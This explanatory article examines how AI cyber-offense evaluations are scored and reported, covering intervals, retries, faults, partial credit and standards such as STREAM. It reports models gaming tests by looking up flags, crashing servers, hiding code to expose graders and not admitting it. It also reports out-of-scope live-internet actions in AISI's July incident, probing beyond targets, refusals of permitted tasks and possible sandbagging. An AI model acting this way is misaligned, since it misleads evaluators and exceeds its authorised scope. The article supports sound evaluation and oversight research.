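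AISI's post on GPT-5.5 gave margins of ±8.7 points for the 68.6% score and ±8.0 points for the 71.4% score. Such a margin can be a standard error, the typical size of an estimate's error, or a 95% confidence interval, which extends about twice as far on each side. A method for computing 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. OpenAI's card gives ±15.9 points for GPT-5.5's 66.7%, about double AISI's margin for a similar score.

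OpenAI's margins are almost certainly 95% intervals. For the 19 tasks out of 21, the usual formula gives exactly the ±12.9 points printed in the card:

`1.96 × √(0.905 × 0.095 / 20) = 0.129`

AISI's ±8.0 is therefore probably one standard error. If so, the 95% intervals are about 56% to 87% for GPT-5.5 and 52% to 86% for Mythos Preview. The gap between the two scores is 2.8 points, with a 95% margin of about ±23 points. Even if AISI's margins were already 95% intervals, the margin on the gap would be about ±12 points, so the figures don't support ranking either model above the other.

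This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise. The added precision could matter for GPT-5.4, which scored 52.4%, 19 points below GPT-5.5. If we use only the averages, the margin of error on that gap is about 25 points, so even this difference could be luck.

A gap of 19 percentage points is four tasks out of 21. Suppose for simplicity that each model either solves a task or doesn't. If the new model solves everything the old one does plus four more tasks, the models differ on four tasks and the new one wins them all. Two equally good models would split four tasks that unevenly 12.5% of the time. If the new model instead solves ten tasks that the old one fails, and fails six that the old one solves, the gap is still four tasks, but equally good models would produce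 a split at least that uneven 45% of the time. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the report gives both models' results for each task.

### Three successes in ten against six

To see how much we can learn from the rise from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 between Mythos Preview's two checkpoints on The Last Ones, we need an interval that works for small numbers. The simplest formula doesn't, because after 12 successes in 12 runs it gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this. If a share p of n runs succeeded, its two ends are:

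`(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96.

| Result | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview, first checkpoint, The Last Ones** | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| **Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones** | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| **GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy** | 11 of 11 completed | 74% to 100% |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy** | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

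The first two intervals overlap a lot, but that alone doesn't settle whether the results differ. Fisher's exact test compares the results directly. If all 20 runs, nine of them successful, were dealt at random into two groups of ten, a split at least as uneven as three and six would come up about 37% of the time, written p = 0.37. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if p is below 0.05.

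That doesn't show that the two checkpoints are equally good. Ten runs each are too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate. With 30 runs each and the same success rates, p would be about 0.04.

The newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, while the first checkpoint never solved it. This makes a real improvement more likely, but AISI's April post doesn't give the first checkpoint's number of runs. Even if it had failed 10 out of 10, the p-value for the comparison would be 0.21.

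### Repeated runs on one network

The lower bound of 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra applies to further runs on Zero Energy under the same settings, not to runs on other networks. If the model had succeeded in 1,200 out of 1,200 runs on Zero Energy, the lower bound would rise to 99.7%, but AISI would still have tested it on one network with one set of weaknesses.

To estimate success on other networks, an evaluator has to test many networks and count each as one example. OpenAI's cyber-range test has 15 small scenarios, and the company reports that GPT-5.5 passed 14 of them. The 95% Wilson interval for 14 out of 15 is 70% to 99%. That interval applies only to scenarios similar to OpenAI's, since the company didn't draw them at random from real networks.

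When AISI calculates time horizons, it accounts for luck in both the choice of tasks and the runs on each task. A program draws tasks at random from the suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then draws runs within each task in the same way. It recalculates the horizon from this resampled data and repeats the process 1,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Resampling only the runs would give a narrower interval, because it would leave out the luck in choosing the tasks.

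### Average success, best run and at least one success

In OpenAI's range test, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. That is a much easier standard than succeeding on a typical trial. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in k runs is:

`1 − (1 − p)^k`

If a model succeeds in 30% of runs, its chance of at least one success in five runs is 83%, so one report could give its score as 30% and another as 83%. The 83% is also uncertain. If the 30% comes from 3 successes in 10 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 60%, and the chance of at least one success in five runs could be anywhere from 43% to 99%.

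OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 trials succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 10% of trials has an 81% chance of passing. Luck can therefore change the ranking. GPT-5.4 passed 11 scenarios and the older GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, because GPT-5.4 failed Firewall Evasion. If both models had a true success rate of 10% on that scenario, exactly one of them would pass about 30% of the time. Reporting the number of successes out of 16 would show whether GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded once or regularly.

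The formula works for a single task, but not for an average over many tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% of AISI's 21 expert tasks at least once in five attempts, but applying the formula to its average score of 52.4% gives 98%. The estimate is too high because extra attempts help only on tasks that a model can sometimes solve, and GPT-5.4 failed all five attempts on six of the tasks. Evaluators should therefore count the tasks solved at least once instead of calculating the number from the average.

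Average success rate is the right measure for an attacker who gets one try, while the chance of at least one success suits an attacker who can retry without being noticed. The best run shows what is possible, but it tends to improve with more runs even if the model stays the same. A model with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of at least one success in 5 runs and a 99.5% chance in 15, so comparing two models' best runs is unfair when one model had three times as many runs.

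The same goes for speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took about a third of its median time, so comparing that run with another model's median would make GPT-6.2 Astra look almost three times as fast as it usually was.

### Runs cut short by faults

AISI lost one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy to an infrastructure fault. A good way to report the result is "11 of 11 completed runs, with one more cut short". "100%" would hide the lost run, and "11 of 12" would count the infrastructure fault as a failure by the model. The choice has little effect here, since the lower bound only falls from 74% to 65% if the lost run counts as a failure.

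How a report counts runs ended by faults matters more when faults are common. Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 20 runs and fails in 10, and faults end the other four. Its success rate is 37.5% over the completed runs. Over all 20 runs, it would be 30% if the four lost runs had all failed and 50% if they had all succeeded. Readers can work out this range if the report gives the number of successes, failures and faults.

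Leaving out interrupted runs is fair only if the faults are unrelated to how the model was doing. Long runs have more time to hit a fault, so leaving out interrupted runs can remove slow failures while keeping quick successes. A model can also cause a fault, for example by filling a disk or crashing the server it is attacking. The evaluator should report what went wrong, how far the run had got and whether they repeated it. They should also set the rule for excluding runs before seeing the results. If they set it afterwards, they may be tempted to blame failures on the equipment without checking successful runs for the same faults.

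### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model in cyber when it came out. AISI used 70 of the 96 tasks in its suite so that it could compare the results with past ones. It gave each model five attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Only eight of the tasks were expert tasks, so each model's expert score is based on just 40 attempts.

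AISI measured each open model's lag by finding a closed model with similar results and comparing release dates:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.2** | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| **GLM-5.2** | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| **DeepSeek V4-Pro** | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
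| **DeepSeek V4-Pro** | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's summary gives the lag for both models as 4 to 7 months, which doesn't fit the last row. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier, and AISI notes that Sonnet 4.5 wasn't at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

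The lag also depends on which closed model counts as similar. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the narrow tasks. Its lag would be about eight months instead of five if measured against GPT-5. AISI doesn't say how close two scores must be to count as comparable. It did find that the same closed models were closest when it used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, so the result is less likely to depend on the smaller task set or the low token budget.

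AISI writes that it "didn't pursue specific elicitation" for the open models, and that its setup probably underestimates them slightly. How much this affects the measured lag between open and closed models depends on how much effort went into eliciting the closed ones. If AISI had adjusted its scaffold over the years to suit closed models, the true lag would be shorter than the one it measured. A report should therefore describe the elicitation for both open and closed models.

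DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past these refusals by repeating the attempt a few times. This is fair if the repeats only replaced refusals, but extra attempts at tasks the model had tried and failed would have raised its chance of success.

Runs with the same token budget also differed widely in cost. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes got past the point where it usually stalled.

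The lag shows how long ago closed models were as good as open models are now. AISI warns that it can't be used to predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If those two models were an unusually large jump, open models could take much longer than seven months to catch up.

The next open-weight comparison disclosed less. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, later that month. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, and the leading US models averaged 76.2% with their system-level safeguards off. But Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the US models are unnamed. Without names, readers can't use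 release dates to estimate the gap in months, or check whether the US models are available to the public.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 runs, the same result that OpenAI's card reported for GPT-5.5, which was released less than three months earlier. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, which is closest to the 16 that AISI reported for Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. The same ten runs therefore give two different estimates of how far Kimi K3 lags behind earlier models. The average number of steps is probably the better guide, because the confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from 2% to 40%.

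### When authors rank their own model

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, compared several models, including alias1, on a large collection of security tests. All six authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias1. Developers often have good reasons to test their own models, and these authors published results that don't favour theirs:

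| Test | alias1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Base (23 simpler CTFs)** | 67% | 75% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| **Cybench (harder CTFs)** | 31% | 46% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| **Cyber ranges** | 50% | 60% (GPT-5) |

They also held contests in which two models each defended a machine and attacked the other's. Across ten types of machine, alias1 beat GPT-5 on two, drew on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, drew on five and lost on two.

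The paper's most favourable claim for alias1 is that it scored more than 2.6 times as much as the next best agent in a separate set of contests. In those contests, alias1 ran in the company's own scaffold and competed against four other coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

That figure compares alias1's best scores from four matches, one against each rival, with each rival's scores from its single match against alias1. Even if all the agents were equally good, the best of four results would beat a single result 80% of the time. The paper also gives averages, in which alias1 took 69.6% of the points and Claude Code and Codex each took 42.6%, so alias1 still led, but by a factor of about 1.6.

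The choice of machines also favoured alias1. The paper used only two of the ten types, Cowsay and Pingpong, and called them representative. Both are in the easiest of its five difficulty classes, and they are the only two on which alias1 had beaten GPT-5. Readers can't rule out that these earlier results influenced the choice, although the machines may have been chosen because they were simple to run, and alias1 had lost to Claude Sonnet 4 on Cowsay. Choosing the machines before any contests took place, or using all ten, would have removed the doubt.

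Each agent had its own scaffold, so the contests compare whole products. They can't show whether alias1 is a better model than its rivals or whether Alias Robotics wrote better software around it. Running the rival models in the same scaffold would help separate the two explanations, although a company's scaffold may suit its own model best.

Alias Robotics also built all ten contest machines, so readers need to know whether anyone used those machines, or similar ones, while training alias1 or adjusting its scaffold. If so, alias1 had preparation for the test that its rivals lacked.

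## Was each success or failure valid?

A success rate depends on what the evaluator counts as a success, so readers need to know that rule. In a CTF, the model usually has to submit the right flag. On a cyber range, the evaluator may count only the final objective, count the steps completed, or give partial credit for milestones.

Even when success means submitting the correct flag, a report should state how many guesses the model was allowed, because a model with unlimited guesses might guess the flag. CAISI searched its records of Cybench runs and found that models often tried to guess flags from words in the task but never succeeded. A flag that names the vulnerability may be guessable this way, unlike an arbitrary one such as `flag{blue-heron-41}`.

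### Sixteen steps out of 32

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, which may be much less than half the work. If the first 16 steps would take an expert 10 minutes each and the last 16 would take 65 minutes each, the total would be 20 hours, which matches AISI's estimate for the range. A model that completed only the first 16 steps would then have done 2 hours and 40 minutes of work, or 13% of the total.

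A model may also be less likely to succeed at later steps. If it had a 98% chance of completing each step in the first half and an 80% chance of completing each step in the second, it would reach the halfway point in 72% of its runs and finish 3% of those runs.

Very different sets of runs can produce the same average. Ten runs average 16 steps if they all stop at step 16, or if five complete all 32 steps and five complete none. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps over ten runs, one of which was complete, so the other nine averaged about 15.

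Evaluators also have to decide how to score steps that a model skips. The router error on Zero Energy let models bypass the outward-facing machines. A model that reached the objective that way could have scored less than 100% if evaluators had simply counted the steps it completed.

### Partial credit on ten CTFs

Al-Kaswan and colleagues used partial credit because in early tests no model captured the final flag in any of their ten challenges. The challenges were of low to moderate difficulty and came from a website that offers practice machines. The researchers turned the published solution to each challenge into a list of equally weighted milestones. Ten models then attempted each challenge three times, with at most 60 actions per run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, reaching 35% of the milestones on average, followed by MiniMax-M1 with 22%.

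Most of these models would probably have scored at or near zero if only final flags had counted, so partial credit revealed differences between them. But reaching 35% of the milestones doesn't mean a model was 35% of the way to a break-in. Models made most of their progress in the first 20 actions and then tended to get lost. Some gained an ordinary user's account and looked for the flag there, without trying to take control of the whole machine.

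The milestones also depend on how the writer described the solution. Three actions described in one sentence may become one milestone, and a model that finds a different route may get no credit for it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no alternative routes in the runs they read.

Somebody must then decide which milestones each run reached. Four human raters shared 60 transcripts (records of a run's messages, commands and outputs), with two raters for each. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.78. The formula is:

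`kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

If two raters agree on 90% of the milestones and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The raters needed hours for each transcript at first and just under an hour with practice, so the researchers automated the job. One AI model summarised the transcript, and a second judged the summary against the milestones. The best pair, Gemini 3 Flash as summariser and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human raters, nearly as high as the raters' agreement with each other. With Grok 4.1 Fast as summariser, the same judge's kappa was −0.26, which is worse than chance, and the other three judges were also below zero. The researchers suspect that weak summaries lose or distort the evidence before it reaches the judge.

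A report that uses automated scoring should name both the summariser and the judge, and state how well their scores agreed with human scores. It should also state whether the evaluator tested the pair on transcripts that were not used to choose it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared 12 summariser-judge pairs on the same 60 transcripts, and the pair that scores best in such a comparison tends to look slightly better than it is.

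### Published solutions

A model can submit the right flag because it saw the solution during training or looked it up during the run. CAISI treats these as separate problems, since a model with internet access can find a solution that appeared after its training ended. In CAISI's Cybench records, GPT-5 succeeded by looking up a solution three times and the older o3 once. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a competitor's write-up, searched it for text in the flag format, and submitted what it found.

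NIST reports that such lookups produced a success in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs. That average includes many models that never looked up a flag, so the effect on one model can be larger. If a model attempts each of Cybench's 40 tasks once, three looked-up flags add 7.5 percentage points to its score.

Blocking internet access stops a model from looking up a solution, but the model may have memorised one in training. Al-Kaswan and colleagues filtered write-ups out of the search results, and the filters worked in the runs they read. But they had chosen only challenges with a public write-up, so they could not rule out that models had seen the solutions in training. An evaluator can change the flag before the test to detect a model that memorised the original flag, but this does not detect a model that memorised the steps for finding it.

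*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) confirmed the problem by adding web search to an existing hacking agent. It proposes testing models in live competitions instead, where the challenges are new. But the tasks keep changing, so a score from March is hard to compare with one from September. A report on older public tasks can at least state when solutions appeared and when the model's training data ends.

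### Shortcuts

In CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a specific known vulnerability to cause an effect on the target server, such as making it stop responding. CAISI found that GPT-4o had instead overwhelmed a server with an endless stream of random data. The grading program recorded a success because the server had stopped responding. On CAISI's internal version of the benchmark, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded through such crashes, according to NIST.

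Whether such a success is valid depends on the claim. It is some evidence that GPT-4o could knock a weakly protected server offline, which may be all a real attacker wants, but it doesn't show that the model could exploit the vulnerability. Readers can also ask whether the shortcut would work outside the test. A real company might well have a router error like the one on Zero Energy, but it wouldn't have a settings file containing the answer to a test, which CAISI found in its copy of Cybench.

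CAISI had not told the models that they had to use the specified vulnerability. Under its new instructions, given in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, causing the effect in any other way counts as a failure. With the old wording, a model could gain an advantage by reading the task more literally than other models did. A report should therefore print the rules along with the objective.

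Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, for example by searching for solutions or probing the testing software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are lower bounds, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

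The 14.1% doesn't mean that one in seven of GPT-5.4's successes was false. AISI says its staff review transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and that it knows of no successful cheating in them. A report should give separate figures for attempted and successful cheating.

### Leftovers from earlier runs

A model can also benefit from an earlier attacker's progress on the same machine. RAND saw one model build on another's progress when it gave its CTFs to Claude Code with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each CTF in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

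RAND treats the reuse of another model's progress as a warning about security, since an attacker's agent could exploit a system that its owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack. Reuse also affects scoring, because if the first model leaves a stolen password or an open back door on the machine, the second model's time and cost cover only the rest of the attack. If model A always runs before model B, B may look faster even when the two are equally good.

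### How should cheating count?

A model's success rate depends on whether the evaluator counts cheating runs as failures, counts them as successes or leaves them out. If a model has 8 successes and 8 failures without cheating, plus 4 cheating runs, these rules give success rates of 40%, 60% and 50%, respectively.

The choice made a huge difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under all three rules:

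| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count as failures (METR's standard rule)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Leave out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count as successes** | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That difference equals about 19 months of progress at the 4.2-month doubling time AISI calculated from METR's earlier results.

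All three rules have problems. Counting a run with cheating as a failure may make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

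METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. If a report has to lead with one figure, METR's standard rule is the safest for claims about the least a model can do, because it counts only honest work, but the worst for claims about what the model can't do. Developers and governments need both kinds of claim, so a report should give the result under each rule whenever the results differ substantially.

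### Failures that don't show inability

If a task is broken, every model fails it. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task, which made it impossible to solve. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, setting off a security alert. A table of scores would not distinguish that run from any other failure.

Models also fail tasks by refusing them. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 runs in which nine unnamed models each attempted 71 CTFs ten times. One model refused in at least 30% of its runs. It typically typed its apology into the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 runs. AISI could not tell whether the model was able to solve the tasks it refused.

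A second model refused in 10% of its runs and triggered its developer's policy filter in 31%. AISI's shorter post, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, attributes the refusals and the filter warnings to two different models and doesn't mention the 30% refusal rate. Someone who read only that post would underestimate how badly refusals distorted one model's score.

Three of the nine models tended to give up by declaring the task impossible, asking for help, or summarising their work and no longer using their tools. AISI thinks different prompts might have kept some models working, so the elicitation may have caused part of the problem. The newest model from each developer hardly ever gave up.

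Equipment can fail too. RAND's staff sometimes had to step in when a program hung. Without their help, a technical fault could have ended a run that the model was about to win, but a report should state how often people intervened and what they did. In one of Al-Kaswan and colleagues' runs, the target machine shut down, and the model scanned the local network and probed other machines until the researchers stopped it. Scoring such a run as a failed attack on the target would make little sense.

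A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, if it expected a high score to lead to tighter restrictions. To do this strategically, it would need some awareness of being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, but this isn't evidence that Sol sandbagged. Transcripts may not show whether a model failed on purpose. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and a model could presumably sandbag without mentioning it too. Evaluators can look for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind, or one that does no better when given a large hint. These patterns can have innocent causes, so a report should describe what the evaluator checked instead of just stating that the model tried its best.

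### AISI's July 2026 incident

Several of these problems occurred together in the July exercise in which models took unapproved actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise tested seven models on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and the developers' classifiers turned off. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the model to treat out-of-scope actions as necessary to solve the task. Models took 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

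AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs a model went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed.

A failure under a misconfigured prompt is weak evidence that a model can't do the task, so a report should separate runs with that problem from the others or repeat them with the right prompt. It should also disclose out-of-scope actions alongside the success rate, because a model can reach the objective by the intended route and still break the rules elsewhere.

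The figure "10 of 122 runs" also needs a breakdown by model. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in one of its 35 runs (3%) and Claude Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 (21%). But the runs weren't independent, because one agent had left public messages online explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs may be weaker evidence of a general tendency than nine independent cases would be. Restoring the test machines between runs would not have removed the messages, because they were on an outside website.

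### What a report should say about its checks

The evaluator should first check that the task is solvable, ideally by having someone complete it by the intended route on the exact version the models receive. AISI is adding such checks after the July incident. A range with no known attack path can't be checked this way, but the evaluator can still confirm that every machine works and that the target account exists. The report should also say what the evaluator reset between runs, including any outside accounts or files a model could have created.

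The report should then say how many transcripts people read and how they chose them. Spot checks easily miss rare cheating. If six of 600 runs involve cheating, a random sample of 30 transcripts has only about a 26% chance of including any of them. Reading all the successful runs is a better way to find false successes. Reviewers also need to read failed runs to find refusals and broken tasks, as AISI did in its study of the nine models.

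AI models can search far more transcripts than people can read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three reviewer models receive the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution. Each gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the system flags a run if the average is at least 5. People then checked every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI found that the reviewers were much more reliable when they had the intended solution, because CTFs hide flags in so many ways that legitimate successes can look suspicious.

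Automated reviewers need testing too. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends designing and validating them in repeated rounds. A report should give the share of known cheating cases that the reviewer caught, since a reviewer that misses one in five will find only about eight cases out of ten. Asking the tested model whether it cheated is a poor substitute, because models in AISI's experiments did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

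Evaluators should also record the scoring. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends saving what the grader received, the rubric it used and the decision it made. Anyone who doubts a result can then check whether the model or the grader made the mistake.

A report can cover most of this in a short paragraph. In an invented example, an engineer solved the range by the intended route before and after the test, and a script restored every machine between runs. The models had no internet access. The grading program recorded 14 successes in 60 runs. Two people read all 14 successful transcripts and 20 randomly chosen failures. An automated reviewer, which had caught nine of ten known cases of cheating, scanned all 60 transcripts. Together they found three refusals, one server crash, and one success in which the model had read the flag from a forgotten backup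 file.

From that paragraph, readers can calculate a success rate of 22% if the cheating run counts as a failure and 23% if it counts as a success. Leaving out the cheating run, the refusals and the crash gives 24%. The three figures are close, so how these runs are counted hardly matters for this model.

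## What do existing standards require, and what may stay confidential?

NIST's guide to security testing, SP 800-115, was published in 2008, long before AI models could attempt break-ins. It tells testers and clients to agree on rules of engagement before a penetration test. These rules set out which systems the testers may attack, which techniques are off limits, when the work takes place, whom to call if something breaks, and how testers must handle any data they obtain. The guide also distinguishes external tests, which start outside an organisation's network, from internal ones, which start inside it and simulate an attack by an employee or by someone who has already broken in.

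A penetration-test report can give these facts in a few lines. In an invented example, two testers worked from 3 to 14 March without the security team's knowledge. They started with an ordinary employee's laptop and login, and they weren't allowed to test the payroll server or send fake emails. A reader can see that the testers never had to get in from outside.

AI evaluators could use the same vocabulary. AISI planned Zero Energy as an external test, but the router mistake made it closer to an internal one, though the models had no login. The description matters even more in a public report on an AI model than in a penetration-test report, because the public has never seen the simulated network, whereas a client usually knows its own.

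MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, shows how to report security tests in public. It maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff imitate a known hacking group on a test network while security vendors' products monitor it. MITRE publishes what each product detected at each step and how the vendor had configured it. It also marks detections that came only after the vendor changed the configuration during the test. It doesn't give an overall score or name a winner.

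In their advertising, several vendors can claim first place in the same round of MITRE's tests by counting different things. Customers can check these claims against MITRE's detailed results. Evaluators of AI models could publish a similar record of each run on a range, including the step it reached and any change of settings. MITRE can also publish its attack plans because it usually imitates a different group in the next round, but an AI evaluator may want to use the same range for years and so need to keep its plans confidential.

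### STREAM's two levels

The closest equivalent for tests of dangerous AI abilities is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline and the interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum level, worth half a point, and a full level, worth one point. Some examples show the difference:

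| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of the test** | Number of tasks, or of subtasks if the model acts as an agent | If the evaluator used only some of the tasks, how many there were and how it chose |
| **Model version** | Versions tested, their safeguards, and whether any matches the released model | If none matches, an estimate of the difference in ability |
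| **Elicitation** | Outline of the prompts, tools, scaffold and environment | Detailed methods, including limits on time or tokens |
| **Uncertainty** | A margin of error or similar measure | Number of runs |
| **Conclusions** | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the evaluator recorded these beforehand |

Two of these requirements are at the wrong level for hacking tests. A report can meet the minimum without giving its token limit or number of runs, although either can change what a failure means. A cyber version of the standard should make both part of the minimum.

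Most of the other criteria carry over easily. Six of the 28 concern human or AI graders and don't apply when a program checks the flag. A report follows either the criteria for tests with a human baseline or those for tests without one, so 20 criteria apply to an ordinary CTF suite with a baseline and 19 to one without. Three of the six grading criteria do apply if an AI model judges partial progress, as in the study by Al-Kaswan and colleagues.

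STREAM also asks evaluators to state which scores would show that a model has a dangerous ability, which would show that it doesn't, and whether they decided this before the test. This would be especially useful for cyber ranges, where an evaluator might write beforehand that one valid success in 12 runs would show that a model can break into the network, but that 12 failures would not rule this out. The evaluator then couldn't quietly treat 12 failures as reassuring afterward.

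The standard is weakest on the network, understandably, since a set of biology questions doesn't have one. It requires only a high-level description of the environment and, for full credit, any major differences from real conditions. Two sentences might be enough: "The model attacked a simulated company network of 20 machines from a Kali Linux computer. Real networks may be better defended." Readers still wouldn't know where the model started, whether the designers planted the attack path, how old the patches were, which protections were off, or whether the model had internet access. They also wouldn't know what the evaluator reset between runs or how it counted cheating and interrupted runs. A cyber version of the standard would need a criterion for each of these.

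Under STREAM, information counts only if it appears in the report itself, so AISI's April post on Claude Mythos Preview would get no credit for the details of The Last Ones that it leaves to a separate paper. The rule is strict for a short post, but it is justified because readers who must piece a result together from several pages can easily combine facts about different checkpoints or versions of a test.

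STREAM describes extending the standard to cybersecurity as "relatively straightforward". No cybersecurity version seems to have appeared yet, so evaluators of hacking tests have to adapt it themselves.

### What do reports leave out?

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently. All three then discussed the scores, voted in the few cases where they still disagreed, and invited the developers to object before settling the results.

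For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one developer's report met the minimum or better, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. Reports on individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's report met at least the minimum for 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of longer biology questions. Google's best result was 5 of 19 and Anthropic's was 11 of 23. None of the reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or specific results that would have changed its conclusions.

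So developers could improve their reports a lot by copying what their competitors already disclose. The study can't show whether the standard changed what developers disclose, because all three reports came out before the standard did. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so a typical report probably disclosed less. Their results don't cover the cyber sections of the reports.

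One of their cases shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. After OpenAI published its report, the test's designers recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick every correct answer. When they tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report disclosed the single-answer format but didn't explain how it might affect the result. Extra hints in a CTF suite could hide a similar difference if the hints let both models solve nearly everything they can.

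In another case, Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts to Google's chart of six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had taken a harder format than the model, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a note under the new chart. Even people who study reporting can struggle to find a fair baseline after a test is over.

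*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of AI benchmarks in general. It lists the facts that should accompany a result, based on a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviews with people who run or use evaluations. The researchers then built software that collects results from existing databases and flags what is missing. The software covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

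The gaps were very large:

- **Settings:** 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting that someone would need to repeat the test.
- **Documentation:** The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation on the list.
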